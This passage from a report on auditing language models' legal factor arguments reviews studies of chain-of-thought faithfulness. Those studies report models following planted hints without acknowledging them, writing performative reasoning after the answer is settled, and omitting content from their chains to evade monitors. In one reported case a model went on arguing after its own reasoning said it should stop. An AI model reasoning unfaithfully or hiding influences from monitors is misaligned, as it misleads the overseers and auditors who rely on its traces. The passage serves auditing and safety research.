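Some sentences mention a factor without showing that the case contains it. One opinion reported as a fact of the case that a driver appeared "excessively nervous", while another sentence commented on how much nervousness should count, observing that even law-abiding people get nervous around police. The two sentences use similar language, and in one run RoBERTa failed to label the first. RoBERTa also found factors that the human annotators had missed, including a driver's refusal, "I don't have to let you search."

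In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues then tested two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as pre-annotators, which suggest labels for people to confirm or reject. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) reports that, in the group's work with GPT-3.5, such suggestions made annotators faster without harming the result, and the experts did not rely on them completely.

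A prompted model can also return a label that is not on the list. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation*, found that GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% to 0.9% of test documents. In their alternative, which resembles SMILE, a model converts each document and label description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program chooses labels for a new document from its nearest neighbours. The program cannot invent a label and does not need retraining when the list of labels changes. On EU laws with 100 possible labels, its average F1 across labels was 0.49, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.2.

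Neither score would be good enough for an audit, though both measure how well programs assign subject headings, which may be harder or easier than assigning factors. The guarantee against invented labels is also less useful than it seems, since one line of code can reject any factor outside CATO's 26. It is much harder to detect when a program assigns F6 (security measures) to a plaintiff who took no precautions, and a retrieval program can make that mistake too.

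More recent results for CATO's own factors look far better. Zhang and Ashley (2026) needed thousands of labelled passages for *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, a study of models' internal workings. One model wrote the passages, which were two to four sentences long and each meant to express a single factor. A second model labelled each passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third resolved disagreements. In a human audit of 220 passages, with the models' labels hidden, the human labels matched the models' on 217 (98.6%).

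These passages were easy to label, however. The researchers kept a passage only if its labels included the intended factor and no others except those that followed from it, which would have removed most ambiguous passages before the audit. A simple program that used only words and word pairs could also tell the passages apart almost perfectly. Zhang and Ashley point out that real cases are longer, contain several factors and involve disputed facts.

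### Why a label is open to argument

Even the short passages leave room for dispute. In one, a company "kept the specifications on a shared drive with no access controls". This passage is labeled F19, meaning that the plaintiff adopted no security measures. The company's lawyer could object that staff might have signed nondisclosure agreements, and that lacking one precaution does not prove the company took no others.

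Case Y, Marlow's dispute with Dent, does not contain F21, that the defendant knew the information was confidential. But Dent signed a promise not to disclose the formula, so Marlow's lawyer could reasonably argue that Dent must have known it was confidential. If a language model cites F21 in Marlow's favour, a program that checks the citation against the case's list of factors will count it as invented, though a lawyer may consider it a fair inference.

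An auditor can run the consistency check with and without each contested factor and ask a lawyer only about those that change the result. Adding F21 to Case Y would leave both verdicts open, because Dent could still win on the disclosure to the suppliers. But if showing the formula to two suppliers is too little to count as disclosure to outsiders (F10), removing that factor leaves Case Y with exactly the same factors as Precedent A, and Marlow must win.

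### Arguing from a given list

Two evaluations led from the University of Pittsburgh left out ascription and gave models the factor lists directly. For *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang and colleagues generated 90 sets of three invented cases, each set consisting of a new dispute and two precedents. They set the generator to about twelve factors per case. In May 2025 they had eight models write HYPO's three-step argument for each set. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared these with the original lists using three measures:

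- *Hallucination accuracy* = (1 − N<sub>H</sub> / N<sub>GT</sub>) × 100%. N<sub>H</sub> is the number of factors that the argument attributed to a case that lacked them. N<sub>GT</sub> is the total number of factors in the three cases, counting a factor again for each case that contains it.
- *Factor utilisation* = (N<sub>U</sub> / N<sub>GT</sub>) × 100%. N<sub>U</sub> is the number of factors that the argument attributed to the right case.
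- *Abstention ratio* = (N<sub>SA</sub> / N<sub>TA</sub>) × 100%. N<sub>TA</sub> is the number of sets for which the model should have declined to argue, and N<sub>SA</sub> is the number for which it did.

Case Y and Precedents A and B contain ten factors between them, counted this way. Suppose an argument mentions F4, F6 and F10 in Case Y, F4 and F6 in Precedent A, and F4 and F10 in Precedent B. Six of these seven mentions are correct, but Precedent B does not contain F4. The argument scores 90% for accuracy and 60% for utilisation. Its one error is still serious, because the promise (F4) distinguishes Marlow from the plaintiff who lost in Precedent B.

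The accuracy measure is generous because it divides the errors by the number of factors available, so an argument that mentioned no factors would score 100%. Dividing by the number of factors mentioned better shows how far to trust each mention. In the example, one mention in seven (14%) is wrong. The fourth column below estimates this error rate from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Utilisation | Share of mentions that were wrong | Abstention |
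|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 0.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.4% | 72.6% | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 10.5% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 11.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% | 0% |

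The scores for accuracy and utilisation come from 30 sets that supported an ordinary argument. In another 30, the researchers swapped the positions of the two precedents, so the models had to look at the outcomes to choose which to cite. Utilisation fell for seven of the eight models, and GPT-4o's dropped from 85% to 77%.

A model could follow the prompt's argument scheme exactly and still score below 100% on utilisation. If the plaintiff's precedent contains a factor for the defendant that the new dispute lacks, N<sub>GT</sub> includes that factor, but no step in the scheme calls for it. Other omissions weakened the arguments. For example, Llama 3 8B failed to mention that in both the new dispute and the plaintiff's precedent, a former employee had brought the plaintiff's development information to the defendant.

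In the last 30 sets, the new dispute shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt told the models to output a fixed phrase and stop in that case. GPT-4o did so in 26 of the 30, but three models never did. DeepSeek's model wrote in its chain of thought that it should stop if it found no common factors, then argued that the new dispute and a precedent shared F6 and F21.

Most of the factors in these unwarranted arguments belonged to the cases they were attributed to, with accuracy ranging from 85% to 99%. A check that each cited factor is present would therefore pass many arguments that have no basis for an analogy. The auditor must also check that the precedent and the new dispute share a factor.

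Mistakes by GPT-4.1 may have affected all these scores. Zhang and colleagues say spot checks showed high accuracy, but give no figure. An auditor could avoid this source of error by requiring models to list their factors in a fixed format as well as writing prose.

### Judging which differences matter

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, by Zhang and colleagues, used such a format to test six models from 2025 on pairs of invented cases with four factors each. Each of the three tasks had 253 problems. The models had to list the distinctions between two cases, judge the role of a single distinction in CATO's factor hierarchy, and list every significant distinction. A list counted as wrong if it missed a factor or included an extra one.

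Every model scored 100% on listing distinctions. The table below shows the results for the harder tasks and the average length of the models' reasoning in tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates one at a time.

| Model | Role of one distinction | Tokens when right / wrong | All significant distinctions | Tokens when right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 23.3% | 6,126 / 7,355 |
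| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 21.7% | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 78.7% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 34.0% | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 22.5% | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 11.5% | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking version | 30.0% | – | 0% | – |

Scores fell on the last task partly because a model had to judge several distinctions correctly to get one answer right, but this does not seem to explain the whole fall. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each one with the 92.1% accuracy it achieved on single distinctions, and its errors had been independent, it would have got all eight right about 52% of the time, but it got only 23.3% of the lists right.

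The rules themselves may be part of the problem. Under the prompt's definition, an arguer can downplay a distinction if "the other case" has alternative support for the same concern. In the paper's worked example, the distinction is a factor in the current case, so the other case is the precedent. But the example applies the test to the current case instead. Both readings give the same answer in this example, but they can give different answers in other cases. If the program that computed the correct answers used the example's reading, it would have marked some models wrong for following the prompt.

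The 30.0% score for the non-thinking version of Qwen3 is also hard to interpret. The paper defines the task as two yes-or-no questions, whether an arguer can emphasise the distinction and whether an arguer can downplay it. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The published prompt contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant, which random guessing would get right half the time.

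Some errors were clearly the models' own. In the problem about an identical product and invasive techniques, gpt-oss-120b listed the identical product as a significant distinction. A lawyer might agree, but the model reasoned in its chain of thought that the precedent has no other support for improper means, which overlooks the invasive techniques. Qwen3's thinking version repeated the definitions many times, but Zhang and colleagues found that it applied them more methodically.

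Wrong answers usually came with longer reasoning. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens for wrong answers than for right ones about the role of a single distinction. The pattern is less consistent than Zhang and colleagues say. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens for its wrong answers on both tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages on the last task differ by only 27 tokens in more than 15,000. Long reasoning does not necessarily cause errors, since a difficult problem could lead to both. Training a model to reason before it answers appears to help a great deal, judging by the gap between the two versions of Qwen3.

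All the models in both evaluations date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't establish the limits of newer models. They do show that a model can be reliable at one step of a factor argument and unreliable at the next, which is a reason for auditors to assess each step separately.

### Letting a program mark the argument

A short conventional program, like the one Zhang and colleagues used to produce the correct answers, can do all three tasks exactly. It only has to compare sets of factors and follow links up the hierarchy. It gives the same answer every time, and a reader can check each step.

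This suggests that people or language models should read the record and ascribe the factors, which requires judgement, while a program makes the comparisons. If a language model also argues for a verdict, it can state its factors, precedents and distinctions in a fixed format for the program to mark. The program would catch errors such as attributing F4 to Precedent B, claiming a shared factor that does not exist, or overlooking a link in the hierarchy. Because it takes the list of factors as given, it would miss any that were wrongly ascribed. Its marks would also depend on the hierarchy and the definition of significance, so lawyers should review both before anyone relies on the marks.

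If a program can make the comparisons, it could also reach the verdict, as IBP did with SMILE's factors. Any errors would then come from the factor list or the program's rules, and the explanation would be a trace of the computation. But many people will want the language model to decide, because it can consider facts that no factor covers. The program can then confirm that the model's argument follows from the listed factors, but the model may have reached its verdict in some other way.

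## What studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness have found

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how often a chain of thought misrepresents what produced the answer. Most of their tests use multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, because a program can easily check whether the answer has changed. None of the tests uses legal verdicts, so the rates below suggest what can go wrong in a dispute like Marlow's, but not how often it would.

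### Four kinds of test

Researchers mainly use four designs, all of which would work on Case Y, the dispute between Marlow and Dent:

- *Planting a hint.* The tester runs the case as it stands, then again with an added line such as "a leading scholar believes Marlow should win". If the verdict moves from Dent to Marlow, the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the scholar.
- *Damaging the reasoning.* The tester cuts the chain short, or changes a step to "Dent promised nothing", and makes the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, it may not have depended on that step.
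- *Asking paired questions.* In separate conversations, the tester asks whether Marlow took better precautions than Pell, the glue maker, and whether Pell took better precautions than Marlow. If the model says yes both times, at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation, however sensible it looks.
- *Reading the internal state.* As a model generates text, its network produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small program, known as a probe, to predict the final answer from them. If a probe can predict a win for Marlow before the chain has discussed Dent's promise, that discussion probably did not decide the case.

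In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues used paired questions to look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that models reason unfaithfully even on ordinary prompts. Like the consistency check that caught the conflicting decisions on Marlow and Pell, paired questions can expose a contradiction, but they can't show what produced either answer.

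### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added hints to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these hints systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so looking thorough is not evidence that a chain is faithful.

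Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched from a different answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It judged that 69.7% of the chains did, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size explained very little of the variation.

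Young also classified the same chains by a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent any chain without them to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these rates of acknowledgement:

| What the hint claimed | Influenced cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
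| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

In Claude Sonnet 4's ratings, the chains of thought were least transparent about the hints involving the professor and the earlier conversation. A legal file could easily contain similar hints, such as an expert's opinion on who should win or the model's own earlier draft.

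Many users see only the final answer, which may disclose less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a search for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers.

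These figures may overstate the gap. The keywords included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in a long chain for unrelated reasons. The prompts also asked the models just to select an option, so a model that left the hint out of its answer was not necessarily hiding it. Still, a factor table would normally be part of the visible answer, and an auditor who read only the table could miss an influence that the chain disclosed.

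### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that such rates depend partly on the classifier, the method that sorts chains into faithful and unfaithful. On the same 10,276 cases, the phrase search alone gave a rate of 74.4%, the search with the panel gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier gave 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the search with the panel gave 94.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. However, Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, and the model may have changed between the studies.

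The classifiers disagreed most about cases involving the professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the search and panel counted a chain as faithful when Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases. A chain might mention the professor's opinion, work through the chemistry and reach the same answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the chain gave the opinion as a reason. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

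Young does not say which classifier is right, and recommends that studies report a range. Young compared the classifiers only with one another, though comparing them with human labels might have helped settle the matter. Much of the dispute, however, is about two different questions. One is whether a chain mentions the professor, which is easy to check. The other is whether it presents the professor's view as a reason, which takes interpretation. Comparing runs with and without the hint is meant to establish a third thing, whether the professor changed the answer.

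### Damaged reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the chains of thought of Claude models. According to Young, they found that the chain's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

Jia and Mu looked for a pattern in that variation. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Across the 21,238 continuations they classified, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of those on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning largely doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks but constrains it on hard ones.

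The type of error differed between these datasets, since only the mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations. Jia and Mu therefore also altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The errors carried through in 64.5% of continuations, so difficulty seems to matter much more than the type of error. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model but was weaker in a small DeepSeek model that had learned to check its own reasoning.

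However, a model that follows an error planted in its chain of thought may not have been using the chain to work out the answer. Among the MMLU subjects, planted errors carried through least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so the model may have followed the error because it was unsure of the fact.

A model's recovery from an error is just as hard to interpret. If a tester changes a step to "Dent promised nothing" and the model still finds for Marlow, it may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have checked the record and found the signed promise. Jia and Mu used another model to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections. The share it classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of its instructions. The rate of wrong answers did not depend on these instructions,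 so it is the more reliable result.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find when two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settled on an answer. At successive points in each chain, they used a probe to predict the final answer, forced the model to answer immediately, and had another model judge whether the chain so far had reached a conclusion.

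On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the chain, well before a reader could identify it from the text. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader gained accuracy over the chain. A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model settled on it. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so some of that model's reasoning was performative even on hard questions. The probe could also predict answers earlier in the largest DeepSeek model than in smaller versions, which suggests that more capable models will need their chains for fewer questions.

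Some of the extra text did reflect changes in the model's confidence. Passages in which a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift in confidence. The evidence was mixed on whether the passage and the shift occurred at the same point.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had generated any of its chain of thought. The researchers then altered the activations to push the decision the other way. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

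An auditor might expect the same split between easy and hard disputes. In Case X, where everything but reverse engineering favours the plaintiff, a model could settle on the verdict while processing the record. Case Y is closer, so the verdict might depend more on the chain. But even a chain that did not produce the verdict can correctly state the reason for it. The model may have settled on Marlow because of the promise and then written a chain that cites the promise. These experiments show when a model settles on an answer, but an auditor also needs to know which facts led to it.

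### How important a step looks

Even when a chain does affect the answer, readers are poor at telling which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its advantage:

A = Q − V

V is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability if it continues from just after. The researchers estimated both by generating 50 continuations from each point. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

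In one geometry problem, the model's chain of thought contained two passages about a possible mistake. They look equally important, but the first had no effect, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps from the text alone. The best of these judges scored a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training improved scores considerably on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but on chains that ended in a correct one, trained judges still reached only 10% to 20% of the achievable score.

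Du and colleagues also ran a hint test on a task closer to a legal verdict than the others. A small model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and decided whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. A chain of thought in this test could mention the hint and still not affect the answer.

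A step with no advantage may still state an essential reason. Suppose a model would mention Dent's promise in every continuation and find for Marlow every time. Advantage measures only what writing the step adds, so the sentence about the promise would have an advantage of zero, even if removing the promise from the record would reverse the verdict.

Importance is difficult to judge from text, which casts some doubt on studies that rely on human readers. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers (23%) to be unfaithful. They attributed about 42% of all the unfaithful chains to reasoning constructed after the answer and 58% to breaks in the logic. The most common signs were skipped steps and selective explanations. The experts agreed closely, but only after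 discussing their differences and discarding the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement shows that they could apply the same criteria, but those criteria may not identify what the model computed.

### Whether an unfaithful chain can still help

An overseer may not need a complete account of a model's reasoning, because a chain that omits some influences can still contain a warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommends monitoring chains alongside other safeguards, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor chains may not last. Researchers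 at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, likewise argued in 2025 that a chain can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's comparison of chains and answers supports this view, since the chains mentioned many hints that the answers left out.

Defenders of monitoring also point out that a model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Boppana and colleagues' results on hard questions fit this view. A model planning an elaborate deception might have to write out its plan, and a monitor could then catch it.

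This is less reassuring for legal verdicts. An auditor of Marlow's case would worry about influences such as a scholar's opinion, a party's name or the order of the submissions, and any of these can sway a model without it needing to write out its reasoning. The argument from necessity applies better to a long comparison of precedents than to a simple bias towards one side.

The conditions that make monitoring useful also appear to be weakening. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little control over what their chains showed. By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can solve more problems without a chain, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated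 text can give models more control over what they write. The researchers acknowledge that these are imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect chains to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out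 of their chains of thought when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

Training might reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards chains for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models whose chains earlier training had made less useful, and it made other models' chains more relevant to their answers. An audit also needs the chain to give reasons for the verdict, since a chain consisting only of "Marlow has the better case" predicts a win for Marlow without explaining it.

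### What a list of factors could expose

A fixed vocabulary would remove one source of disagreement between classifiers, since checking whether a justification cites F10, the disclosure to outsiders, doesn't require interpreting a paragraph. If someone else has already ascribed the factors, the list also exposes selective explanations, like the one that left out the chemist. An issue tree exposes some skipped steps, such as a verdict for Marlow with no finding on whether Dent owed a duty of confidence.

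An auditor can use precedents to catch some rationalisations even when nobody knows what caused them. Suppose a planted opinion leads a model to find for the defendant in Case X. The only reason the model could give is F16 (reverse-engineerable), and Precedent A rules that reason out, so the auditor would catch the error without knowing about the opinion.

In Case Y, the influence of the same opinion could go undetected. The precedents allow either verdict, so whichever side the scholar favoured, the model could list factors that are grounded and consistent with the precedents without mentioning the scholar. Hints probably have the most influence in such balanced cases, where checking against the precedents is least likely to reveal it.

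Restricting a model to CATO's factors could even hide an influence that the model would have disclosed in free text, such as a scholar's opinion, for which CATO has no factor. An auditor should therefore keep the chain of thought as well as the factor list. The auditor might also require the model to report anything else that affected its decision, though the hint studies suggest that such reports would be incomplete.

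A better safeguard is to run the case several times with and without the suspected influence. If the verdict reliably changes while the factor list stays the same, something outside the list made the difference, and the auditor does not have to judge how faithfully the chain of thought reports the model's reasoning. The auditor must already suspect a particular influence to know what to remove. The auditor also cannot tell from the list alone whether the model settled on the verdict first, or which of the listed factors affected it most. To test these, the auditor has to change the stated factors, the facts or the law.

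The scholar's opinion may change the list of factors as well as the verdict. A model that has read the opinion might decide that two suppliers are too few for F10 to apply, and without F10, Precedent A requires a win for Marlow. To prevent this, someone who has not seen the opinion should identify which factors apply before the model decides the case.

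## Whether the verdict follows when the stated factors are edited

A model that lists its factors before giving a verdict appears to work the verdict out from the list. An auditor can test this by editing the list, leaving the record unchanged, and asking the model for a new verdict. Case Y, the dispute between Marlow and Dent, suits this test because the precedents allow either verdict on the full list, but only one once either of two factors is deleted. Deleting F4, Dent's promise, makes the list match Precedent B exactly, so Dent must win. Deleting F10, the disclosure to the suppliers, makes it match Precedent A exactly, so Marlow must win. The auditor has to try both edits, because a model that always found for the plaintiff, Marlow, would still give the right verdict after F10 is deleted.

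### Editing the structure and keeping the question

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on twelve openly available language models, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion weights. Each model wrote an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then an answer. The researchers chose four benchmarks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, so that every edit has one correct result:

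- *RiceChem* (1,233 cases). The model marks each item in a chemistry rubric true or false for a student's answer. The grade is the number of true items.
- *AVeriTeC* (178 cases). The model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, then finds the claim supported or refuted.
- *TabFact* (1,252 cases). The model writes a query that checks a statement against a table, then gives the query's result.
- *CRUXEval* (788 cases). The model traces the variables in a short computer program line by line, then gives the program's output.

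None of these tasks comes from law. RiceChem comes closest to factor ascription, since the model has to decide which items on a fixed list appear in a text.

If a model's structure was correct, the researchers corrupted it so that the rule gave a different answer, and if it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. They then gave the model the same question, with the edited structure as the start of its response, and had it add only the final answer. In one RiceChem case, a model marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly gave a 6. Another response was inconsistent before any edit, with four items marked true but a grade of 6. After the researchers corrected the checklist to two true items, the model gave a 2.

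They used these measures:

F<sub>ID</sub> = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub>]

F<sub>Strong</sub> = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m<sub>i</sub>) = y<sub>i</sub> and C(m′<sub>i</sub>) = y′<sub>i</sub>]

Δ = F<sub>ID</sub> − F<sub>Strong</sub>

Here m<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the model's structure and answer in case i, and m′<sub>i</sub> and y′<sub>i</sub> are the edited structure and the new answer. C is the fixed rule, N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The gap Δ is therefore the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure at first but not after the edit. These are the averages over the twelve models, calculated from the published results for each:

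| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after it | Consistent both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63.3% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 17.7 points |
| AVeriTeC | 69.8% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 24.2 points |
| TabFact | 29.2% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 7.3 points |
| CRUXEval | 46.3% | 30.3% | 22.8% | 23.6 points |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four benchmarks, which matches the results if one leaves out the largest model. They conclude that the structures influence the answers but do not reliably determine them.

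The gap is an imprecise measure, though, because arithmetic mistakes can also produce it. Suppose a model always relied on its checklist but added it up correctly only 63% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would be right both times in 40% of cases, leaving a gap of 23 points, which is more than the average gap on RiceChem. A fall in consistency after the edit is better evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. On RiceChem the fall was small, and on TabFact consistency rose. But on CRUXEval, consistency for the largest model, a Qwen model, fell from 74% to 17%. An edited trace is no harder to finish than the original, so this model was probably working out the answer from the program rather than its trace.

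Most models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones, especially on RiceChem and TabFact. Human review needs the opposite, because a reviewer edits a list to repair it. If the same held for factors, adding a missing F10 would change a verdict less reliably than deleting F10 from a correct list. However, the researchers could correct only structures that the models had got wrong, and those may have come from harder questions.

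The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers turned off reasoning mode in those that had it. A model that reasons at length might apply the rule more accurately. It might also check the edited list against the record and ignore it, as a model can with a damaged chain of thought. The auditor wants to learn whether the verdict depends on the list, and in that case it would not, even if it were correct.

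### Instructions, training and an external program

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make the answer follow the structure. The simplest was to tell the models that someone might have altered the structure and that the structure took priority over the question. The most forceful version of this instruction, which called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", raised the share of cases consistent both times by an average of about 3 points on RiceChem and 6 on AVeriTeC across the twelve models. The effect varied widely between models. On AVeriTeC, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights rose from 50% to 76%, while the largest Qwen model fell from 10% to 1%.

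The researchers also trained two models, each with about 8 billion weights, on pairs of responses to edited structures. One response in each pair followed the edit and the other kept the old answer, and the training made the first kind more likely. The Qwen model improved from 52% to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, it slipped from 31% to 29%, even though its accuracy on the task rose from 63% to 92%. The Llama model gained 12 points on CRUXEval, where its results varied widely between training runs, and no more than 3 points elsewhere. This training teaches a model to follow a list of factors, but doesn't ensure that the list it writes reflects how it reached its answer.

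The most effective remedy was to have an external program do the last step instead of the model. On RiceChem, for example, the model filled in the checklist and passed it to the program as a row of true and false values. The program counted them, and its output became the answer. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the remaining gap was below 3 points in most combinations. The exceptions included two of the smaller models on RiceChem, which had trouble copying the checklist into the required format and had gaps of 26 and 18 points.

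That result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that computes the answer from a list always follows the list. The test now measures only whether the model passes on the list it was shown. A gap can also be small because a model's answers never matched its queries, which is why one Llama model had no gap on TabFact even without the program. The baseline gap is uncertain too, since the paper reports 63 points for one Qwen model on AVeriTeC in this comparison and 41 in its main results.

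Using the program also lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval. Accuracy hardly changed on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, the models had averaged 82% when they wrote no checklist. A program carries every error in the checklist through to the answer, whereas a model that answers freely can still be right despite them.

### Unable to compute, or not using the list

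For most of the results, Somov and colleagues argue that the program succeeded because the models had relied on their structures but had difficulty applying the rule, which the program applied perfectly. For CRUXEval, they argue that it succeeded because it stopped capable models from bypassing the trace and computing the output from the code.

The experiment with the program cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both the calculation and the chance to avoid it. The results before and after the edit are more informative. Inability explains RiceChem fairly well, since consistency was similar before and after, and several of the larger models had small gaps. Bypassing explains the largest models' collapse on CRUXEval. AVeriTeC is harder to interpret because its published instructions tell the model to base the verdict on the checklist but do not give the rule for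 combining the answers. A model might therefore have used the checklist but applied the wrong rule, although the prompt also included worked examples.

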